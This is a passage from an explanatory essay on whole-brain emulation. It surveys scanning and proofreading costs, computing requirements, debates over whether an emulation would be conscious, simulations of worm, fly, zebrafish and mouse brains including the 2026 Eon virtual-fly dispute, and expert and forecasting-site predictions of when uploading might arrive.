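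In the worked example, the human brain has 2,400 times the volume of the mouse brain. At the Wellcome Trust's rates, imaging a human brain in five years would take 48,000 microscopes and cost $480 billion to $720 billion. Nobody will build that many microscopes, but the figures don't include any improvement in the technology. The imaging could also take as long as necessary, because the tissue is preserved.

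Expansion microscopy may be a cheaper way to image brain tissue. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells when it absorbs water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, but a 16-fold expansion in each direction moves objects from 20 to 320 nanometres apart. One team used this method to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace all the cells in it. At that pace, a single microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. The Wellcome Trust's plan for electron microscopy would take 100 microscope-years, so expansion microscopy is not yet faster. Its main advantage is that chemical labels survive the process and can show which proteins are where.

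### Tracing the cells

Each image shows only cross-sections of cells, so software has to match the cross-sections of each cell from one slice to the next. It sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two neurons. People then find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading.

Better software has already made reconstructing neurons much quicker. In a 2018 project on the fly brain, reconstructing a neuron took a person 11.2 hours on average. A later project on the same images needed 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still take about 14 million person-years, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to follow than a fly's.

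The Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. That is at least 20 times the cost of the imaging. At the same price per neuron, proofreading a human connectome would cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

Those cost estimates may already be out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues cite new tracing methods that make at most a tenth as many of the key errors as earlier ones, and say this makes proofreading cost roughly the same as imaging. If that held for a whole human brain, the cost would fall from trillions of dollars to hundreds of billions. So far, however, the claim concerns volumes of about a cubic millimetre. The largest human sample imaged in enough detail to show individual connections is less than a millionth of a brain, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

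The research organisation E11 Bio has tried a different approach, using viruses to make neurons in a mouse produce varying combinations of 18 proteins, which serve as a barcode. If each protein is either present or absent, there are about 262,000 possible combinations, so two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if the images between them are damaged. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with single-colour labelling. But the neurons have to make the proteins while the animal is alive, so a person who wanted to be uploaded this way would first need a virus to reach neurons throughout their brain.

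### Computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for large scanning facilities to limit emulation. Computing power is now the requirement closest to being met, at least for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain needs about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single current AI chip is fast enough but has less than 0.3 terabytes of memory, so the model would need at least four to seven chips.

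If a human neuron takes as much computing power and memory to emulate as a mouse neuron, emulating a human brain would require up to about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips to hold it. AI companies already run larger clusters. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and no real human wiring diagram.

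When an emulated brain is spread over thousands of chips, the signal from a firing neuron may have to reach thousands of other neurons, many of them on different chips, and the processors can end up waiting for messages. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider memory and the connections between chips to be the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains.

These estimates treat a neuron as a single point or divide it into five compartments. The roadmap's level 5 uses about 10,000 compartments per neuron. If a faithful emulation needs that much detail, it needs 10^22 operations per second, thousands of times more than the fastest supercomputers provide. Supercomputers therefore come close to meeting the computing requirement only if the simple models are good enough.

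### What a scan leaves out

An electron microscope shows the location and size of a connection between neurons, but it shows very little of the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly and how fast the receiving cell responds.

One remedy would be to record the brain at work before scanning it, then adjust the model until it behaves the same way. For mammals, recording is the requirement furthest from being met. Researchers can film about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, or about 1 percent of the neurons in its brain, using molecules that glow when a cell is active. At two frames per second, the film misses most individual signals. Light also scatters in tissue, which hides everything more than about 1.5 millimetres down. In humans, surgeons have inserted a probe during operations and recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, roughly one in 860 million, for 10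 to 20 minutes.

Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect recordings of whole mammalian brains in the foreseeable future. They propose to work out how structure determines function in worms, young fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply the rules to mammals. Nobody has done this yet, and extra money may speed it up less than the rest of the project. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a rich sponsor can buy more microscopes and computers, but that spending does less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons.

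Researchers can infer some of a neuron's function from its structure. For example, a neuron with a smooth surface and a certain shape probably inhibits the cells it connects to. Expansion microscopy can add chemical detail, and one team has mapped more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. But a mouse brain contains many other molecules, including 500 to 850 different peptides, many of which carry signals. Researchers might not need to measure all of them if neurons fall into a manageable number of types and a few markers identify each type.

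However, researchers can infer little about what a person has learned from the types of their neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an emulation that behaves like a typical member of the species and one that keeps a particular individual's memories and skills. Average values for each cell type might be enough to produce typical human behaviour, but uploading a person requires capturing individual differences. If memories depend on molecular changes that the scan misses, the emulation would be a plausible human being but not the person scanned.

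The scan would also lose the brain's activity at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that people have kept their identity after comas, and after near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity. They expect an uploaded person to forget only the period just before the scan. This is a good reply about electrical activity but not about missing molecules, because the brain of someone who nearly drowned still has its receptors in place when it warms up.

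### Signals outside the usual models

Most large simulations treat the brain as neurons that send electrical signals through fixed connections, but real neurons also communicate in other ways. Some chemicals drift through the tissue and affect many cells at once. Supporting cells called glia can excite or inhibit the neurons around them. Neurons may also influence their neighbours through electric fields.

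The roadmap estimates what each of these possibilities would add. Simulating the glia would require at least ten times as much memory, but much less than ten times as much computing, because their chemical signals take seconds rather than milliseconds. Electric fields would need about ten terabytes of memory, which is little compared with the rest of the model.

Some critics object that brains are analogue and computers digital, but a computer can represent a voltage as finely as necessary, and precision beyond the brain's own noise would make no difference. Others have proposed that neurons use quantum effects. The roadmap cites estimates that such effects would last at most 10^−13 seconds in the brain, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect the signals between neurons. Supporters of quantum theories reply that some unknown mechanism might protect the effects, but they have no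 evidence of one.

These answers deal better with the computing requirements than with the biology. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would very likely need undiscovered neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond and so affect mood, learning and perception. The roadmap's summary table lists these as only a minor problem, on the grounds that they would resemble the known ones. Elsewhere, the roadmap more accurately calls building quantitative models of all these interactions "a sizeable challenge". Adding a chemical to a simulation takes a few lines of code, but finding out what it does to each kind of cell can take years of experiments. In 2025, most models still left out neuromodulators.

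An emulation would also have to change as it learned. Real neurons grow and lose connections over days and months. The roadmap suggests that a model could ignore the birth of new neurons if it only had to run for a few days, but an uploaded person would presumably want to keep forming memories for longer.

### Whether a brain needs a body

People deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, so an emulated human would need a body and surroundings, either simulated or robotic. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the roughly 600 muscles of a human body would take about 10^14 operations per second, and that simulating surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several times as much. Together, the body and surroundings would take less than a thousandth of the computation needed for a level 4 brain emulation.

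The body also supplies the brain with hormones, nutrients and other chemicals. A model might have to track 2,000 or more of these, but simulating them takes little computation because their levels mostly change over seconds or longer.

The spinal cord is more of a problem because it learns and may store some of a person's control over standing and walking. If researchers scanned only the brain and attached a standard spinal cord, the emulated person might be practically paralysed for months of subjective time while the brain and cord adapted to each other. Scanning the person's own cord as well would avoid this with little extra work, since it weighs only 2.5 percent as much as the brain. The need for a body is therefore a good argument against emulating a brain in isolation, but it adds little to the difficulty of uploading.

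### Whether a simulation would be conscious

Meeting every requirement described so far would not necessarily show that an emulation was conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness as a separate criterion of success but set it aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave it out.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch argues in his 2019 book *The Feeling of Life Itself* that even a perfect simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. He relies on neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that how conscious a system is depends on its integrated information (Φ). Roughly, Φ measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do if the system were split into separate pieces. The light sensors in a digital camera do not affect each other, so together they have no integrated information, however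 detailed the picture. The neurons of the cortex influence each other through dense loops, and cutting those loops would greatly change their activity.

In this theory, Φ depends on which physical parts of a system affect which others. Each transistor in an ordinary computer directly affects only a few others, and the wiring stays the same whether the computer is simulating a brain or adding up a spreadsheet. The simulation reproduces the brain's loops in software but not in the physical wiring, so Koch concludes that the computer's Φ is negligible. He compares this to a simulated black hole, which does not pull the programmer into the computer.

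Koch's reasoning implies that a machine might be conscious if its physical circuits were connected like a brain's.

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, reject the comparison with the black hole. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and they think consciousness is more like addition than gravity.

Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If their consciousness faded along the way, they would go on sincerely describing vivid colours while seeing less and less, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Koch can reply that chips wired like neurons might keep Φ high. On his view, experience would disappear only when an ordinary computer took over the work of the chips. But the person's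 behaviour would not change at that point either, so Koch still has to accept that someone could be completely wrong about their own experience.

Aaronson showed that under integrated information theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ (the theory's measure of consciousness) than a human brain, even if it did nothing that anyone would call intelligent. He takes this as a refutation of the theory, while Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Koch's reason for denying that emulations are conscious depends on this disputed theory. Rejecting the theory would remove that reason, but it would not show that emulations are conscious.

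Building an emulation might not settle whether it is conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom write that apparent success would be persuasive evidence that the same mental states can occur in different physical systems. But Koch's theory also predicts that an emulation would appear to succeed and would insist it is conscious, so that result would give him no reason to change his mind. Someone who took his argument seriously could still choose to be uploaded, but only into hardware with physical connections like those of a brain.

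## Attempts to simulate animal brains

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers have built models that reproduce a few behaviours of worms, flies and young fish, and one model of the fly brain has correctly predicted the results of experiments on living flies.

### What would count as success

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on a person's diary would not qualify. It might imitate the person's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. They also say a "whole-brain" model should include at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons.

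Researchers can test whether a model works for the right reasons by checking its predictions against recordings of brain activity that they did not use to build it. They can also switch off the same neuron in the model and the animal and compare the effects, or compare how the model and the animal behave in new situations. A successful emulation would have to pass such tests across everything the animal does, including learning. It should also fail when researchers scramble its wiring, because if a scrambled model does just as well, the real wiring does not explain the model's success.

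There is no agreed standard for passing these tests. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* sets a strict one, requiring an upload to do everything the original fly could and to respond to new situations as that fly would have. No model comes close to meeting it, or even to matching the full behaviour of a typical member of a species.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, by the usual count. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing cells by hand on printed microscope images. The diagram showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

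The diagram combined parts of several worms and had a large gap in the ventral cord. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) criticises earlier attempts to fill this gap, which assumed that some neurons were typical of others. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms. As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for a simulation.

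The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm, from the ion channels in its cells to the movement of its body. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the simulated neurons to the body, so the worm cannot respond to what it touches or smells. It cannot follow a chemical to its source, find a comfortable temperature or learn.

OpenWorm also lacked data on how each cell responds to signals. Experimenters had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project had to use values from other species. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour directly, experimenters must cut open an immobilised worm and record from one or a few cells at a time.

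The Chinese project BAAIWorm (2024) added the missing feedback from the body. Its simulated worm has 136 neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do. The team checked its models of five neurons against electrical recordings and based the other neurons on these five. It then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. This resemblance is weak evidence that the model works the way a real worm's nervous system does, because many different settings could produce similar activity. The model also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one kind of behaviour.

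In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well the wiring between a worm's neurons predicts the signals that pass between them. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while filming how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

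Many of these signals are neuropeptides, small molecules that can affect any cell with a matching receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" network. The network is dense, and several of its main hubs are neurons that scientists had barely studied. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes a newer simulation that also omits signals that travel outside synapses. In this simulation, the neurons that act together form different groups than they do in the measured signals, although the two studies cover different sets of neurons.

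Another approach is to ignore the biology and train a neural network on recordings of worm brains. One such network, trained on data from 284 worms, could predict their neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would require data from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation and not an emulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because no part of the network has to work the way the worm's brain does.

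Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system for four decades but have not emulated the worm. This shows that wiring alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Researchers have had tools for activating worm neurons with light only since 2005, and nobody has recorded 90 percent of the worm's neurons at once. In 2023, a group of researchers proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues think a well-funded joint effort could probably fill many of the gaps. So far, the work has been spread over many laboratories, none of which has all the necessary skills.

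### The fruit fly

The best evidence that wiring can predict behaviour comes from fruit flies, even though a fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm has. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model with 127,400 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and it drifts back when they stop. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52. Two equations describe this:

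dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving, and time is in milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 for every synapse between the two cells if that neuron excites this one, and falls by the same amount if it inhibits it. Software had predicted from the microscope images which effect it would have. According to these equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need several inputs in quick succession.

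Shiu and colleagues were free to choose only one of the model's parameters, 0.275. They took the others from earlier research and did not train the model to behave like a fly.

The team first tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron called MN9, which helps lift the proboscis, fired. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons on only one side, the MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's real wiring.

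The team then compared the model with living flies, sometimes using results from its own earlier experiments. It used flies genetically modified so that light could switch chosen neurons on or off.

| What the model had to predict | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Whether activating a cell type makes the fly extend its proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| That ten cell types known to respond to sugar do so | 10 of 10 |
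| That activating each of these ten can trigger feeding | 8 of 10 |
| That silencing a neuron weakens the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| That silencing a neuron does not weaken it | 4 of 5 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because only 14 of the 106 cell types made flies extend the proboscis. Always predicting no extension would have been right 87 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the model. More importantly, the model correctly identified ten of the 14, with only one false alarm.

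The model's unexpected predictions are stronger evidence. Scientists had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding on weak sugar but could not stop it when the sugar was strong. Living flies behaved the same way.

The model also identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had linked to grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae with its front legs. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to one of these neurons, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78, but the model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. Recordings in living flies confirmed this. The second group probably has a weaker effect because it also activates neurons that inhibit the target, though nobody has tested this in flies.

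Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 percent held. Without the 106 in the first row, 84 percent did.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may be why the model failed to predict that Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, triggers feeding. Its prediction for another cell type, Usnea, was also wrong, and Usnea probably relies on neuropeptides. The model leaves out neuropeptides that act over long distances, as well as gap junctions, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. It cannot learn, so it would respond to the same drop of sugar in the same way every time. It works well for short paths from a sense to a muscle, but these tests provide little evidence about memory or navigation.

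Researchers have also modelled the fly's visual system. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the model can predict the behaviour of individual neurons in a living brain. The researchers combined the fly's wiring with training on a visual task, so the model's predictions do not depend on wiring alone.

### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, cleaning dust off itself, and eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal". *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, an announcement on Human Progress, said that the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. This figure is probably the 101 out of 106 from the feeding test. If so,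 it covers one movement, not the behaviour of a whole fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turned events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar, into activity in the model's sensory neurons. It then read the activity of a few output neurons and translated it into commands such as "turn" or "groom".

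Eon's staff chose these translations by hand. One kind of neuron set the walking speed, two others controlled steering, and MN9 triggered feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and they work in groups. Eon did not simulate the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns such commands into leg movements. Instead, software already trained to imitate walking flies moved the legs. The video also showed activity in the visual system, but Eon describes this as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

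*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the body groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar, and otherwise walk. The body could already do all three. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of a neural network trained on fly behaviour. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain is accurate.

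Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point with an experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between them, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, said that a random network connected to the body the way Eon had done it might walk too. He added that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one.

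Brunton's result applies most directly to systems that learn the link between brain and body. The Transmitter says that Eon's system learned this link, but Eon says that it set the link by hand and used learning only for the body's movements. Eon showed no comparison with scrambled wiring. The earlier experiment with shuffled connections suggests that a fly with scrambled wiring would usually fail to eat when it touched sugar, so the real wiring probably helped determine when the virtual fly fed, though this is still far from an upload.

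Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 research and now works at Eon, told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has argued that there are different levels of uploading. By that reasoning, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and so is almost any model based on a connectome. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

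A newer connectome covers the nerve cord as well as the brain of a male fly, with about 166,000 neurons. By September 2026, people were posting videos in which virtual flies based on this connectome played the video games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single track, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other tracks.

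### The zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly, but its brain has about twice the volume. The larva is transparent, so researchers can film most of its brain while it is alive. One dataset, ZAPBench, contains recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish, made over about two hours while the fish did nine tasks, such as reacting to flashes of light or moving patterns. The recordings have about one frame per second, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

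A neural network trained on this film of a fish's brain activity predicts what the brain will do next, but its predictions get worse further into the future. Adding data from two other fish did not help. The network has no body, and it does not use the brain's wiring because nobody had finished tracing it. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the fish's connectome, or wiring map, to be finished within about a year. Researchers could then test a model against activity from the same brain that supplied its wiring. Shiu and colleagues had to test their fly model on flies other than the one whose wiring they used.

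Other teams have simulated single abilities. One modelled about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that controls eye position. The team took the wiring from one fish, but the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Another team built simZFish, a simulation that reproduced the way larvae swim to hold their place when their surroundings seem to move. The team put the same controller into a robot, which used its cameras to hold its position in flowing water. They had based the controller's network on recordings of brain activity, and each unit stood for many neurons, so the robot's success does not show that they had reproduced the fish's brain.

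### The mouse

Researchers have mapped only pieces of the mouse brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons, almost as many as a fly's entire brain, and 523 million synapses. It makes up about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, and the same volume would be about 0.00007 percent of a human brain.

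By 2025, people had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Even a perfect map of the cube would be hard to test the way the fly model was tested, because the cube does not contain a complete path from the eye to a muscle. Many of the nerve fibres that enter it start elsewhere in the brain, so anyone who simulates the cube has to invent their signals.

Some teams have built detailed models of larger cortical circuits by using statistical rules to guess which neurons connect. These models can help researchers study how such circuits behave, but they do not reproduce any particular mouse's brain. Even the project that aims to image ten cubic millimetres would cover only 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain.

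According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, within two years. This schedule looks unrealistic. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse connectome allowed about five years for imaging alone. Eon would also have to find out how the neurons respond to signals, which nobody has managed even for the 302 neurons of a worm.

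## Expert forecasts of uploading, and whether AI or emulation comes first

Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of AI researchers when, or whether, anyone will upload a human mind. The surveys that reached thousands of them were about human-level AI and its consequences. The other sources are a vote at a 2006 conference, one item on Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, and a small 2025 survey about conscious computers. Neuroscientists and volunteers on forecasting websites have answered the question more directly.

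### AI researchers

The AI@50 conference took place at Dartmouth College in 2006, 50 years after the workshop there that launched AI as a field. The participants included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reproduces some of their votes. In one, they voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 110 who answered, 46 percent chose a date within 50 years, 40 percent chose a later date and 14 percent chose never.

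The same audience was much more pessimistic about AI in general. Of 123 people, 81 percent thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Many therefore seem to have expected scientists to explain the brain before machines could match it. AI companies have since built capable language models without that explanation. The vote is also only loosely relevant to uploading, because emulation requires a copy of a brain, not a theory of thought.

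In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute the most to human-level AI. Respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked, and 29 percent ticked whole-brain emulation. The share was 46 percent among people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence and zero among the 29 highly cited authors. These figures imply that about 23 percent of the other two groups combined chose it.

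With a sample of only 29 people, the survey may have missed a small minority who favoured emulation, but probably not a large one. If one in ten of all highly cited authors had favoured it, a random sample of 29 would still have included none of them about 5 percent of the time. The item also did not measure whether respondents thought emulation was possible, since someone who expected human-level AI in 2040 and emulation in 2100 would have had no reason to tick the box.

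In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people which kind of "digital mind", or computer system capable of subjective experience, would come first. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median probabilities were 50 percent for a machine-learning system, 15 percent for a brain simulation, 10 percent for some other design, and 20 percent that no digital mind would ever exist. Yet respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, giving them 88 percent compared with 70 percent for machine learning. In their comments, they said they still expected machine learning to come first because of the money going into AI and the record of large brain projects, such as the European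 Human Brain Project, which they thought had failed to meet many of its goals.

The 15 percent is not the chance that emulation will arrive before human-level AI, because AI could surpass people at everything without being conscious. An emulation built decades later might then be the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously.

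### Neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, received answers from 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 came from a list of experts on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rate was 12 percent for the engram experts and 7 percent for the COSYNE group. About a quarter of those who started the survey did not finish it.

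The respondents had to imagine an animal's brain flawlessly preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. Scientists would have a detailed map of this brain's structure and recordings of brain activity from other members of the species, but no recordings from this animal. The respondents then estimated how likely it was that someone could, in theory, build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain".

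The median answer was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded from the animal's brain cells before preserving the brain. The engineering analyses also suggest that a scan alone may leave out too much. Nobody can yet make such recordings across a whole human brain, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to be uploaded from a preserved one.

Many neuroscientists are more certain than the median of 40 percent suggests. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Engram experts had a lower median than the others, 30 percent instead of 50, but there were so few of them that the difference could be chance. Respondents also tended to guess that their colleagues would answer much as they had, so many may not know how divided their colleagues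 are.

The disagreement stems from differing views of what a memory is. About 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. But only 46 percent agreed that a perfect snapshot of a brain, including its individual molecules, would be enough to read out one specific memory, and 32 percent disagreed. Nearly half thought recordings of changing brain activity might also be necessary.

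Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that an emulation of each species would have existed. The medians were:

| Species | 10 percent confident | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

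Even the earliest date for a mouse is well over a decade after Eon Systems' own target. The human dates are rough, because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150, 2200 and "never". Their 90 percent confidence in a human emulation by 2200 is also hard to reconcile with their earlier answer, which gave only a 62 percent chance that a full structural map and recordings would suffice even in theory. Some respondents may have expected scientists to find other kinds of data that would supply what was missing, while others may have assumed that emulation is possible when they chose a date.

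COSYNE attracts people who build models of the brain, who may be more hopeful about emulation than neuroscientists in general. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving people for possible revival. However, the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no special reason to reply.

### A model of the arrival date

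Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, calculated a date from separate guesses about the technologies involved. In his model, a human emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready:

arrival date = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

The model draws each date at random, within limits Sandberg chose, and repeats this 100,000 times. For hardware, it picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a level of biological detail, usually near the one that tracks voltages and currents within each neuron. It then finds the year in which that budget buys enough computing power to simulate a brain at that level. In the model, serious research on scanning begins within 30 years and takes about ten years to succeed. Neuroscience research starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more.

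The results depend heavily on how the price of computing changes:

| Assumption about computing power per dollar | Median arrival | Middle half of the runs | Computers never suffice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth levels off (main data) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of runs |
| Growth levels off (another data set) | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of runs |
| Growth stays exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | no runs |

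The dates leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives, and all of them assume that it is possible in the first place.

The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* about the assumption that growth levels off. In an early version of the model, this assumption brought the cost of computing close to a permanent floor by about 2040. Removing the floor delays the median date for emulation by half a century in Sandberg's calculation, because a single exponential curve follows the slow growth of the whole historical record and misses the faster growth after 2000.

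Hardware is the last technology to arrive in 56 percent of the main runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. This is partly because Sandberg expected an emulation to need a lot of detail inside each neuron. If much simpler neuron models are good enough, today's largest computers are already nearly powerful enough, and the date depends mainly on neuroscience. Sandberg considers neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, since nobody will know which past projects it resembles until the work is well under way.

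Sandberg also put no limit on the cost of scanning, which at present prices would far exceed the billion dollars the model allows for computing. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues more broadly that most forecasts of emulation cover only some of the technologies it requires, and may leave out one that is slow to develop. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses. It is more useful for showing which guesses most affect the result than for the date it gives, 2064.

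### Forecasting websites

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, 173 people have answered the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). In October 2025, their median estimate was November 2073. The range shown beside it was 2042 to 2207, so the forecasters were almost as uncertain as the neuroscientists, though their median was about 50 years earlier.

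Forecasts for the worm depend heavily on the definition of success. A page for a related question, *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped and revealed* (2021), lists two. One gives a 33 percent chance that someone will upload a worm before 2030 "to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists". The other gives a median of 2063 for a digital model that reproduces everything the worm does with at least 90 percent accuracy, though only ten people had answered. The neuroscientists' median date for the worm, 2045, falls between those dates.

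Forecasts on smaller websites are more optimistic. Traders in the play-money market *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* put the chance at 80 percent, although the rules also require more than 75 percent of philosophers of mind to agree that the person's identity survives. Philosophers seldom agree that widely, so the traders may have overlooked this requirement. The neuroscientists' median estimate of the chance of a human emulation by 2100 was below 50 percent, without any such requirement.

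Most of these forecasts combine judgments about how hard emulation is and whether AI will help. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey had no section on AI. A neuroscientist who answered 2125 may have pictured a century of ordinary research. If so, the answer is weak evidence of when emulation would arrive in a world with superintelligence.

### Hanson's case for emulations first

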